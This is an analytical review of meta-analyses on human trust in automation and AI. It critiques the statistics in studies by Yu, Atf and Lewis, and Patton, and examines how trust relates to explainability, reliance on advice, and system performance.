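When journals reject small studies with weak results, the small studies they publish tend to show larger effects than the big ones. Egger's test checks for this pattern. For the whole sample, the thesis reports z = −.17 and p = .086, which do not match. A z of −.17 would give a p of about .87, so the z was probably −1.7. Neither value is significant, but a test that combines 592 effects of different factors can miss a bias in the results for any one factor.

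The tests for individual factors are more informative. The test for performance was significant (p = .004), with larger effects in smaller studies. Publication bias could cause this, but so could the setting, because the offline studies of performance were smaller (about 90 people each on average, compared with about 430 for the online ones) and had higher correlations. People who meet an AI in a laboratory may notice its mistakes more. The test for the task performer was also significant, but with smaller effects in smaller studies.

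A second check, trim and fill, estimates how many studies would have to be added to make the scatter of results symmetrical. The estimate was zero for performance and six for the task performer. Yu reports these counts without the adjusted averages, so readers can't see how much the missing studies would change the results.

Yu calculates that it would take 1,374,366 unpublished studies with no effect to make the overall result non-significant. This "fail-safe" number is impressive but not very useful, because it concerns only significance and assumes that the hidden results average zero instead of being negative. For performance alone, the fail-safe number is 43,126, but 68 hidden studies of typical size with no effect would halve the average from .24 to .12.

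To find outliers, Yu measured how far each study fell from the average and how much the average changed without it. Yu reports seven outliers in the text but lists ten in the appendix. Removing them changed most averages by .04 or less, but removing one study of 986 people lowered the average for emotion from .34 to .07. The method can miss a problem that several studies share. For instance, the average for propensity to trust is .25 with all 12 effects but .12 without the two for which questionnaire reliability was not reported, and neither of those two is among the outliers.

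### Publication year

Yu also tested whether the effects of 24 factors differed by year of publication, and found that four did: transparency, openness, task risk and social influence. About one significant result would be expected by chance. The published p values are consistent with an analysis that treated each year as a separate category, which can show that years differ but not whether an effect is growing or shrinking.

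Nearly all the articles date from 2019 to 2023, so the test covers about five years of research. Yu finished collecting data before studies of generative AI became common, so the stable result cannot show whether the same factors matter for trust in ChatGPT.

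## A meta-analysis of explainability and trust in AI

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies of explainability alone and concluded that it contributes to trust but is not the main source of it. Developers often assume that people will trust an AI system more if they can see the reasons for its output. From 2017 to 2021 DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI (XAI) to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems. Yu's average correlation of .26 for transparency gives the assumption some support, but transparency was only one of 30 factors in that meta-analysis.

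### The size of the correlation

Atf and Lewis's random-effects average correlation between explainability and trust is r = .196 (95% confidence interval .174 to .218), which converts to a d of .40. The correlation is about halfway between the usual benchmarks for small (.10) and medium (.30), though Atf and Lewis call it moderate. Explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variance in trust.

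The paper describes a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a digital platform that showed their individual carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation did little to win their trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers had built it, not a company seeking profit.

Atf and Lewis report the main result twice, with different figures. The last row of this table shows the interval that each pair of r and z values implies.

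| | Results tables | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| r | .196 | .194 |
| Published 95% interval | .174 to .218 | .174 to .210 |
| z | 17.1 | 7.68 |
| Interval implied by r and z | .174 to .218 | .144 to .244 |

The figures in the results tables are consistent with each other, unlike those in the later text. The heterogeneity figures also support the tables. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78.3% and a between-study variance of .009. If 78.3% of the observed variance comes from real differences between studies, sampling error adds about .0025 to the variance of each study's result, as expected for studies of nearly 400 people. With 90 studies, the 95% interval is then .196 ± 1.96 × √(.0115/90), or .174 to .218 again.

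A between-study variance of .009 means that the true correlations have a standard deviation of about .095, so 80% of them should lie between .07 and .32. If they follow a normal distribution, only about one in 50 is negative. This is a narrow spread for studies that differ so much in their systems and explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, reports more mixed results. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, had mixed effects in seven, had no significant effect in one and decreased it in one. But such a count can exaggerate disagreement, because small studies often miss a real effect.

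The fixed-effect average is .204, slightly higher than the random-effects average. Fixed-effect weighting gives large studies more weight than random-effects weighting does, so this comparison shows no sign that small studies with unusually strong results inflated the average.

### Explanations shown and explainability rated

Atf and Lewis use "explainability" to mean describing a model's inner workings or the reasons for its behaviour. They distinguish it from "explicability", which also covers accountability. For example, a bank makes its loan software more explainable by listing the inputs that lowered an applicant's score. To make the software explicable, the bank must also give the applicant enough information to challenge the decision.

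Researchers can study explainability by showing an explanation to only some participants and comparing the two groups' trust. They can also ask all participants how understandable the system seems and correlate the answers with trust. As with ratings of reliability, participants who generally like the system may give higher ratings for both understandability and trust. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy on the task.

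Atf and Lewis do not specify which of the two their correlations represent. They count 40 studies with interactive dashboards and 30 that used methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Many participants therefore probably saw explanations. But a researcher can show everyone the same dashboard and correlate their ratings of it with their trust. That correlation gives no evidence of how much they would trust the AI without the dashboard.

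The published heterogeneity is large enough that the two kinds of study could differ substantially. If the true correlation were .10 in half the studies and .29 in the other half, the average would be about .195 and the variance about .009, almost exactly the published values. If the lower correlation came from the studies in which researchers showed or withheld explanations, the effect of providing an explanation would be about d = .20, half of what the pooled average implies.

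In an experiment reported in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants with the help of an algorithm's suitability scores. Half of them also saw bar charts of how qualifications such as grades and English skills had affected each score. People with the charts felt that they understood the algorithm better, averaging 3.04 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58 without the charts, but they did not report more trust in it. The correlation between having the charts and trust was −.04, with a 95% interval of about −.17 to .09, which excludes the meta-analysis's pooled correlation of .196. The experiment tested only one type of chart, so it can't show whether explanations in general increase trust. But a study that correlated trust with how well people felt they understood the algorithm could have reached a quite different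 result.

People can also feel that they understand a system when they don't. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs. Highlighting showed which part of each graph had supposedly determined the AI's answer, and the researchers varied how correct the highlighting was. Participants' ratings of their understanding were only weakly related to how well they predicted the classifications (r = .24 at most). When the researchers analysed each level of correctness separately, they found a relationship only among people who had seen fully correct explanations, and even in that group only some predicted well above chance. In practice, users seldom know whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell when to rely on their sense of understanding.

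### Selecting and converting the studies

Atf and Lewis searched three databases for computer science papers from 2017 to 2024 with both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords. This search would miss an experiment on "explanations" or "interpretable" models unless it also used the word "explainability" there. Haag (2026) searched more broadly in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looking for several names for explainable AI, for types of explanation, and for methods such as LIME and SHAP, and then following citations in both directions.

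Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they describe 30 of their 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods, such as interviews and observation. Some of these studies may have turned interview answers into scores, but Atf and Lewis do not explain how each one produced a correlation.

It also does not explain how Atf and Lewis converted other statistics into correlations, and the method can change the result considerably. Suppose 50 people rate their trust in a program with and without explanations, and a paired test gives t = 4. A common shortcut, r = √(t²/(t² + df)), gives .50, but this figure is inflated because the same people rated both versions. If their two ratings correlate .70, the difference in trust is about .44 standard deviations of the raw ratings, which converts to an r of .21. Readers can't tell whether the pooled average includes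 inflated values like .50. Haag avoided the problem by leaving out experiments where the same people worked under several conditions, and by naming the measure used for every comparison (Hedges' g).

Atf and Lewis chose a random-effects model after a test showed heterogeneity. The model was the right choice, but the test is a poor reason for it. Haag chose the same model because the designs, tasks and participants differed, which is a better reason. With 90 studies, the test was unlikely to miss much variation, so choosing the model after the test probably didn't affect the result.

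More seriously, Atf and Lewis report no test of moderators, although real differences between studies make up 78% of the observed variance. They had already sorted the studies by type of explanation, how users saw it and how researchers measured trust, so they could have compared, for instance, the 60 studies that used questionnaires with the 30 that used qualitative methods. It would have been even more useful to separate studies that showed people explanations from studies that asked people to rate a system's explainability.

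### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Even a well-established increase in trust would not by itself show that explanations help. Atf and Lewis acknowledge this by distinguishing "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. Their definition of trust includes both, so a sales pitch and an honest account of a system's limits could each contribute to the positive correlation.

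Atf and Lewis also describe a study by Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations increased trust in a model's predictions more for false claims than for true ones. They see a danger of over-reliance in this result, but the extra trust was deserved if the model had correctly labelled those claims as false. To tell whether an explanation helped, researchers have to record whether the advice was right and whether people followed it. The goal is appropriate dependence (most papers call it "appropriate reliance"), which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

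Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured both. They showed 240 people used-car advertisements with photographs, specifications and a price. A language model advised them on whether each price was reasonable or too high, and half the participants also read its reasons. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers selected the advertisements so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

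In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers, some of them wrong. The explanations gave reasons why an answer was supposedly correct, not how the model had produced it. This table shows how often participants in the two experiments accepted the advice. The figures from Kim and colleagues are for answers without links to sources.

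| Experiment | Advice | Accepted without explanation | Accepted with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| | Wrong | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Kim and colleagues | Right | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% |

(Participants in the second experiment accepted more wrong answers than right ones because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

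In the car experiment, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points. The small rise in acceptance of wrong advice was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the effects on right and wrong advice. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that explanations helped people spot errors. Participants mostly gained by agreeing more often with an adviser that was usually right. Accepting all the advice would have made them right 75% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the most successful group, which saw explanations and extra detail about the advice.

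That extra detail was two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, people who could see them rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% among people who saw just the overall verdict. Mishra and colleagues had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right.

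Explanations can also increase dependence on wrong advice without changing reported trust, so a trust questionnaire alone can miss this harm. In the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, the algorithm's scores were 40% too low for three of the six applicants. The bar charts explaining the scores should have exposed the mistake, because they showed, for example, English skills counting against an applicant whose CV described her as fluent. But people who saw the charts gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

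More trust may both help and hurt people's use of AI advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants who reported more trust were better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting wrong advice.

Haag's meta-analysis estimates the net effect of such gains and losses on the accuracy of people's decisions. People who had AI advice with explanations did considerably better than people with no help (g = .52), but only slightly better than people who had the advice alone (g = .09, 95% interval .01 to .16, 7,706 participants). In the car experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, an effect of .09 would be about one percentage point. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the effect of adding explanations was .05 and not significant.

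The pooled effect on trust (d = .40) is more than four times the .09 for accuracy. This comparison is rough, because the two meta-analyses cover different studies and the figure for trust may partly reflect ratings of explainability. But it is still a reason to doubt that explanations improve decisions as much as they seem to increase trust.

Some additions to an AI's answer do help people reject wrong advice. When Kim and colleagues gave participants links to sources instead of an explanation, acceptance of right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%, and acceptance of wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. Participants opened a link only about 28% of the time, but many who disagreed with the model said its answer conflicted with the sources.

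Flaws in an explanation can also help readers reject a wrong answer, if they notice them. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction like this than when there was no explanation. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such a contradiction, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of the effect.

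## Whether people who report more trust depend more on automation

In the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, charts explaining an algorithm's scores made people more influenced by its mistakes but didn't change how much they said they trusted it. The meta-analyses mostly pool reported trust. If that is a poor guide to behaviour, a factor with a large pooled effect on trust may make little difference to how people use a machine.

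### How researchers measure trust

In a 2021 review, Kohn and colleagues counted more than 30 measures of trust, according to Patton. The measures range from questionnaires to heart-rate variability and eye movements. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

The most common questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven of its statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Respondents rate each one from 1 to 7.

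Jian and colleagues' trust scale is popular, but expert reviewers for George Mason University's HRI Scale Database (2025) found gaps in the evidence supporting it. They point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how. The reviewers also found no report of a validity test in the original paper.

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 answers. A person who averages 5 on the trust statements and 4 on the distrust statements then gets the same score, 4.6, as a person who averages 4 and 2.6, even though the first reports more trust and more distrust.

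Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people observe and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single score. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which weakens the link between positively and negatively worded items and may explain part of this result.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of how well people use generative AI, describes a more favourable test. In this 2025 study, McGrath and colleagues validated the scale for current AI applications and developed a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The short version also predicted people's intention to rely on the AI, but that intention was self-reported too.

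Many researchers alter the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few check whether the altered version still works. They also disagree about what to ask. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 articles, 13 of which gave no clear definition of trust. Nearly all measured beliefs about qualities such as competence or reliability, but only 24 measured the emotional side of trust, such as whether the AI seems caring. A pooled effect on "trust" can therefore combine answers to quite different questions.

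### Behaviour used as a stand-in

Other researchers infer trust from people's behaviour instead of using questionnaires. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of behavioural measures, uses the term "demonstrated trust" for following an AI's advice because the AI is trustworthy. But researchers can't tell from behaviour alone why someone followed the advice.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 reasoning questions and then had them discuss five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. The researchers describe this as participants learning to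 trust the helpful model more.

Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the helpful model and 48% for the unhelpful one, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Someone can accept an argument without trusting whoever makes it, so these figures don't necessarily show that people trusted an adviser that was always wrong about as much as one that was always right. Conversations also persuaded people much more than a hint that only named the answer, so the arguments probably had some effect.

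### Recalculating the average correlation

To find out how closely trust and dependence go together, researchers have to measure them separately. Patton searched for studies that had both a trust questionnaire and a record of automation use, reliance or compliance. The 25 correlations ran from −.23 to .71 and averaged .15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variance in dependence. (The discussion in the dissertation gives the average as .13.)

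The simple average of the listed correlations is .145, and weighting them by sample size gives .165. Both calculations count many participants more than once, because the 25 correlations come from only 10 papers. This table averages the correlations within each paper:

| Paper | People behind each correlation | Correlations | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues (2020) | 26 | 1 | .47 |
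| Tenhundfeld and colleagues (2020) | 23 | 1 | .47 |
| Pharmer and colleagues (2021) | 72 | 1 | .45 |
| Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) | 80 | 1 | .31 |
| Muir and Moray (1996) | 6 | 2 | .28 |
| Chien and colleagues (2020) | 120 or 360 | 5 | .25 |
| Wang and colleagues (2011) | 25 or 26 | 3 | .16 |
| Davenport and Bustamante (2010) | 100 | 2 | .06 |
| Huegli and colleagues (2022) | 58 or 98 | 6 | .02 |
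| Lee and Moray (1992) | 18 | 3 | −.19 |

Counting each paper once raises the average to .23, with a 95% t interval of .07 to .38. Weighting the papers by their approximate number of participants gives .21. The average rises because the three papers with the highest correlations have only one each, while the paper by Huegli and colleagues has six that average almost zero. A correlation of .23 accounts for only about 5% of the variance. It is close to the .26 that Yu found between questionnaire and behavioural measures of trust in AI.

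The true average could be a little lower. Patton notes that Wiczorek and Meyer reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance but gave no figure for the correlation between trust and compliance, which was not significant. Treating the missing figure as zero lowers the average across papers from .23 to .21.

The studies are more consistent than the published range of correlations suggests. The highest correlation, .71, comes from six people, and its 95% interval runs from about −.24 to .97. Among samples of at least 58 people, the correlations range from −.22 to .45. This range is still wide, and some of the variation may depend on which behaviour the researchers recorded.

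Two of the papers reported correlations for both compliance and reliance. Trust correlated −.06 with compliance and .17 with reliance in the paper by Davenport and Bustamante, and −.12 and .16 on average in the paper by Huegli and colleagues. People who trusted these systems more were slightly more inclined to assume all was well when there was no alarm, but no more inclined to act on alarms. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

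*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) describes an experiment by Jackson and colleagues that shows more clearly how trust scores can fail to predict behaviour. The experiment compared a perfect automated aid with aids that were right 70% of the time. False alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts, but false alarms reduced compliance more and misses reduced reliance more.

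### Why the correlation could be low

Poor measurement is one possible reason for a weak correlation between trust and dependence. If the true correlation is .35, but a single-question trust rating has a reliability of .60 and a short behavioural test has a reliability of .70, the expected observed correlation is .35 × √(.60 × .70), or .23. A badly timed rating can weaken the correlation further. If researchers ask about trust only at the end, a failure in the last minute can lower the rating after nearly all the behaviour has taken place. Patton accepted trust ratings from any point in a study.

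A study may also give everyone the same aid, so that differences in trust have to come from the people themselves or from which errors they happened to see. The aid's reliability can strongly influence both trust and dependence, but it can't produce a correlation between the two across people when it is the same for everyone.

Other explanations imply that trust really has a limited influence. One is that people also consider how confident they are in their own skill. Someone who rates her trust in an autopilot at 6 out of 7 may still steer by hand if she rates her own skill at 7, while someone who rates his trust at 4 may leave the autopilot on if he rates his skill at 2. In one of Patton's own experiments, which simulated warehouse management, people used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence was low. Task difficulty made no difference in that experiment, but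 it did in a later one that compared the easiest and hardest levels of a ship-detection task.

People may also have little choice about whether to depend on automation. If airport rules require screeners to search every bag that sets off an alarm, they all comply every time, whatever they think of the alarm, so their compliance can't correlate with their trust. Patton cites a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir, which proposed that trust and dependence are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide, or when they can't judge how much the automation is helping.

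Heavy workload can have a similar effect, because an overloaded operator may need the automation's help to keep up. Patton found only three usable studies that varied workload, and their results conflict. In one, trust and compliance were higher under heavy workload, but reliance was lower. In another, neither trust nor reliance changed. In the third, people trusted the automation less under heavy workload but looked at it less.

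*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested several of these explanations together. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four five-minute trials in which they managed four simulated tasks at once. They could switch on automation for any task themselves, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. They filled in a questionnaire beforehand about their general propensity to trust automation, and the scale by Jian and colleagues after each trial.

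Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators left the automation on. The type of task did predict whether they chose to switch it on:

| Task | Trials in which aviators switched on automation unprompted |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 of 68 |
| Tracking a target | 51 of 68 |
| Communications | 25 of 68 |
| System monitoring | 24 of 68 |

Workload predicted whether participants accepted prompts, with workload ratings averaging 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. Raising the automation's reliability from 70% to 90% did not significantly change how much they used it, perhaps because both levels seemed good enough.

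The results for task and workload are informative, but the study had too few participants for its failure to find a relationship with trust to be informative. If the true correlation between trust and dependence across people is .23, a sample of 17 aviators has only about a 14% chance of detecting it. Repeated trials make it easier to detect changes within each aviator, but they don't increase the number of aviators being compared.

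### Differences between people and changes in the machine

Trust and dependence can both change with the machine's performance even if they are only weakly correlated across people. Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied reliability, and found that both measures rose with it, though trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence.

These two findings are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose three groups work with aids of low, medium and high reliability. Their average trust is 40, 60 and 80 out of 100, and they follow the advice 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. The group averages correlate perfectly. Within each group, though, both measures have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between them is only .15. An analyst who pooled the three groups would find a correlation of about .35.

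All three correlations are accurate, but they are useful for different questions. A manufacturer deciding whether to improve an aid needs the comparison between groups. An employer who wants to know which operators will overuse the aid needs the correlation within a group, and a trust questionnaire would help little with that.

The correlation between trust and dependence can change sign when experimental conditions are analyzed separately. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, the correlation between trust and agreement with the AI was .425 across all participants, but −.35, −.17 and −.35 within the three conditions, which differed in what the AI explained. People with little trust may have checked the evidence, found that the AI was right, and agreed with it. One participant reported checking the AI's claims because of a lack of trust.

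But for these negative correlations to produce an overall correlation of .425, the conditions would have to differ hugely. If they explained equal shares of the variance in trust and in agreement, each share would have to be at least 55%. That is a lot to expect from changing the explanation, so the reported signs may also be wrong.

### Trust and watching the machine

How often people check a machine might reflect their trust better than whether they use it, since a pilot can leave an autopilot on and still watch it anxiously. Patton averaged the correlations between trust and monitoring separately and got −.14, so people who trusted automation more watched it slightly less. Without one study, the average was −.31, which Patton considers strong enough that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

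That study was left out because its participants had to click to reveal extra information, which takes more effort than a glance. They also clicked more when they trusted the automation more (r = .35), so leaving the study out changes the result a lot.

Three correlations from two papers remain. Two of them (−.25 and −.27) come from the same 35 people, who reported two kinds of trust, and the third (−.41) comes from six people. Weighting the two samples by size gives an average of about −.28, with a 95% interval of roughly −.54 to .05 even if sampling error is the only source of uncertainty. Including the omitted study changes the weighted average to .05. So the evidence in the dissertation does not establish that monitoring is a better sign of trust than dependence.

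A separate analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), gives the idea some support. It combined three experiments in which people worked with an automated monitoring system. People who had more trust in the system's performance looked at it less often. Trust in how the system worked, or in what its designers intended, showed no such relationship. This makes sense, because looking at a display mainly shows whether the machine is doing its job. However, the evidence is limited to three experiments from one research group.

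In a later experiment, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) found that people's trust in an automated agent's performance rose during the session, while they looked at the monitoring task less. They may have looked less because they trusted the agent more, but they may also have become bored or more skilled at the task. Both trends could occur even if the people whose trust rose most were not the ones who looked away most.

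### Recent studies of trust in AI

Patton's average comes mostly from studies of alarms, vehicles and other automation. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured both trust in AI and some form of dependence on it, and the strength of the relationship varies with how the researchers measured dependence.

The strongest correlations come from studies that used only questionnaires. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), people's trust correlated .44 with how often they said they used generative AI and .59 with how important they said it was to them. A generally favourable attitude could have raised all these answers. Using AI often is also different from accepting a particular piece of advice, since a person can consult a chatbot every day and still check everything it produces.

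The relationship was weaker when researchers observed a decision. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants gave their view of an expert position before and after talking with an AI. Between 38% and 44% of participants in each condition switched from approving the position to rejecting it, and the researchers counted such a shift away from the experts as reliance on the AI. Of several kinds of trust, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the shift, and this result was only just significant after adjusting for participants' initial opinions (standardised coefficient = .209, p = .040). A questionnaire that averaged all the kinds of trust might have shown no relationship.

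Trust can also change without a detectable change in dependence. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows researchers how the claims in a language model's answer relate to evidence in academic papers. Twenty-six people used both this interface and a plainer one. They trusted the language model less with the more detailed interface (d = .44), but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. A sample this small could miss a moderate change in reliance. People may also have trusted the language model less but the interface as a whole more.

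In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students said they had little trust in AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, which the researchers attributed to social barriers. For example, a student may trust a professor's answer more but find it easier to ask a chatbot. The comparison is between sources of help rather than between students, so it doesn't show that the students who trusted AI least used it most.

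*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review, found that researchers mostly treated trust as an attitude or a predictor of adoption. Few directly measured how much people relied on an AI after its performance had deteriorated, so more studies of this would be especially useful.

### What a pooled effect on trust predicts

The average experimental effect in the 2016 meta-analysis of trust in automation was .48 standard deviations. A factor that raised trust by that amount, and affected dependence only through trust, would raise dependence by about .11 standard deviations (.23 × .48) if the correlation of .23 were entirely causal. With Patton's average correlation of .15, the increase would be about .07. An experiment would need about 1,300 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting even the larger increase.

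This calculation suits a feature such as a friendlier voice, which gives people no new reason to use the machine beyond their opinion of it. It would be misleading for reliability, because people who see an aid give good advice may follow it more often whether or not they would call their attitude trust. For reliability, Patton and Wickens's finding that dependence rises about half as fast as trust is a better guide, although "half as fast" depends on the scales used and doesn't mean that d would be half as large.

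A meta-analysis of questionnaires can also miss factors that change behaviour directly. The aviators accepted more prompts when they were busy, but their workload may not have changed their opinion of the automation. A meta-analysis of dependence therefore has to pool behavioural results separately, and keep correlations between people apart from differences between conditions. Yu compared questionnaire and behavioural results, but few factors had enough behavioural studies for a sensitive comparison.

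Reported trust may still be worth knowing when it doesn't predict use. Patton gives the example of an operator who has to depend on a system she distrusts. She may use it as much as a trusting colleague does, but with more stress, and she may give so much attention to checking it that her other work suffers.

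## How strong the evidence is that performance matters most

Hancock and colleagues concluded in 2011 that a robot's performance influences trust more than anything else they examined. Their experimental figure for performance came from only two studies, so the conclusion needed more support. The later meta-analyses cover far more studies but don't clearly provide that support.

### The estimates side by side

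This table compares performance with the strongest other factor in the 2011 work on robots, in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, and in Yu's work on AI. The ranges are 95% intervals, and those for robots were recalculated to allow for differences between studies.

| Meta-analysis | Type of effect | Performance | Strongest other factor |
|---|---|---|---|
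| Robots (2011) | Experimental (d) | .71 (k = 2) | Robot attributes: .47 (k = 8), .12 to .82 |
| Robots (2011) | Correlational (r) | .34 (k = 5), −.23 to .91 | Environment: .11 (k = 4), −.22 to .44 |
| Automation (2016) | Experimental (g) | .53 for all machine features (30 studies in total) | Human factors: .49 |
| Automation (2016) | Correlational (r) | .41 for all machine features (16 studies in total) | Human factors: .16 |
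| AI (2025), all studies | Correlational (ρ) | .24 (k = 68), .18 to .30 | Attitude to technology: .65 (k = 8), .37 to .93 |
| AI (2025), surveys | Correlational (ρ) | .36 (k = 38), .25 to .47 | Experience with AI: .47 (k = 5), .16 to .77 |
| AI (2025), experiments | Correlational (ρ) | .15 (k = 29), .09 to .20 | Transparency: .25 (k = 61), .20 to .30 |

The figures for automation combine performance with the machine's other features. Perceived ability had the highest correlation with trust in the AI studies (.70), but it is a rating of performance, so it isn't a competing factor. Yu gave separate averages for surveys and experiments only where the two seemed to differ, so the last two rows could be missing a stronger factor.

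Performance has the largest estimate only for robots. Even for robots, the interval for attributes includes the performance estimate of .71, and the correlational interval for environmental factors lies entirely within the one for performance. For automation, the estimate for the machine's features is higher than the one for human factors by .04 in the experiments and .25 in the correlations. Chance could explain both differences if the automation studies varied as much as the robot studies did.

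In every row for AI, another factor is ahead of performance. The interval for attitude to technology does not overlap the one for performance. However, a designer can't easily change how much people like technology in general. In the surveys, the intervals overlap too much to rank the factors.

The last row fits the claim that performance matters most least well. In Yu's experiments, the average for transparency converts to a d of .52, compared with .30 for performance. The difference between the two correlations is .10, with an interval of about .03 to .17. That interval is somewhat too narrow, because some participants probably contributed to several effects. The "experiments" also include ordinary correlations from studies that manipulated something else. But this comparison uses many more effects than the 2011 comparison between performance and attributes.

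*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* found that reliability and anthropomorphism both predicted trust. This doesn't show which matters more, since two significant effects can differ greatly in size.

### How far apart the machines were

A drop in reliability from 95% to 60% is a much bigger change than a slightly warmer voice. If the drop affects trust more, that may be only because the experimenter changed reliability more than the voice.

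Ross's experiment tested six levels of reliability, from 75% to 99%, so it can be used to estimate how much the choice of levels matters. Her correlation of .29 between reliability and trust implies that each percentage point of reliability adds about .037 to d. The next table applies that figure to an invented comparison and to the levels chosen in three experiments. One of them, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), had people judge whether statements were truthful with the help of an AI's predictions. Another, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), had people evaluate plans made by a language model or by conventional planning software.

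| Levels of reliability | Experiment | Expected d |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 97% | Invented | .07 |
| 75% and 95% | Ross's main experiment | .73 |
| 54% and 89% | Judging truthfulness | 1.28 |
| 50% and 100% | Evaluating plans | 1.83 |

The effect in the second row is close to the .71 that Hancock and colleagues took from Ross's study. The last two rows are rougher estimates, because they depend on the same straight line continuing below 75%.

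By this estimate, the average effect of robot attributes in 2011 (.47) is equivalent to the effect of a difference of about 13 percentage points in reliability. An experiment comparing two aids would therefore tend to find that performance matters more than attributes if their reliability differed by more than that, and less if it differed by less, and either result could be correct for the aids tested.

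A wide gap in accuracy may be realistic. The 50% figure in the planning experiment was meant to approximate the accuracy others had observed in practice, although each planner made only two plans, so "50%" meant one correct plan and one incorrect one. The same participants also used a version that explained its plans and a version that let them refine the plans. This avoids comparing different groups of people, but any ranking of these factors would still apply only to that gap in correctness and that style of explanation.

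To rank the factors fairly, researchers would need to know how much each one varies among the machines people actually choose between.

### Actual and perceived performance

Yu's performance category includes both a system's accuracy, which can be a fact about the machine, and its "perceived usefulness", which is a participant's opinion. Opinions about performance can be hard to distinguish from trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants rated 15 predictions by an AI, and their trust in a prediction correlated .87 with their estimate of its accuracy. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses estimated accuracy as an indirect measure of trust. That is reasonable if the two are so closely related, but in that case correlating perceived performance with trust is close to correlating trust with itself.

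Asking about usefulness and trust on the same questionnaire can also raise the correlation between them, because some people habitually give higher ratings than others. Yu found an average correlation between performance and trust of .15 in experiments and .36 in surveys, and a moderate habit of this kind would be enough to explain the difference. If the habit accounted for a quarter of the variation in both ratings, and the rest of the two ratings correlated at .15, the observed correlation would be .25 + (.75 × .15), or .36.

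Another possible explanation is that participants in experiments fail to notice how well a machine performs. To tell the two explanations apart, studies would need to measure the machine's actual accuracy and have the same people rate both its accuracy and their trust in it, preferably on different occasions.

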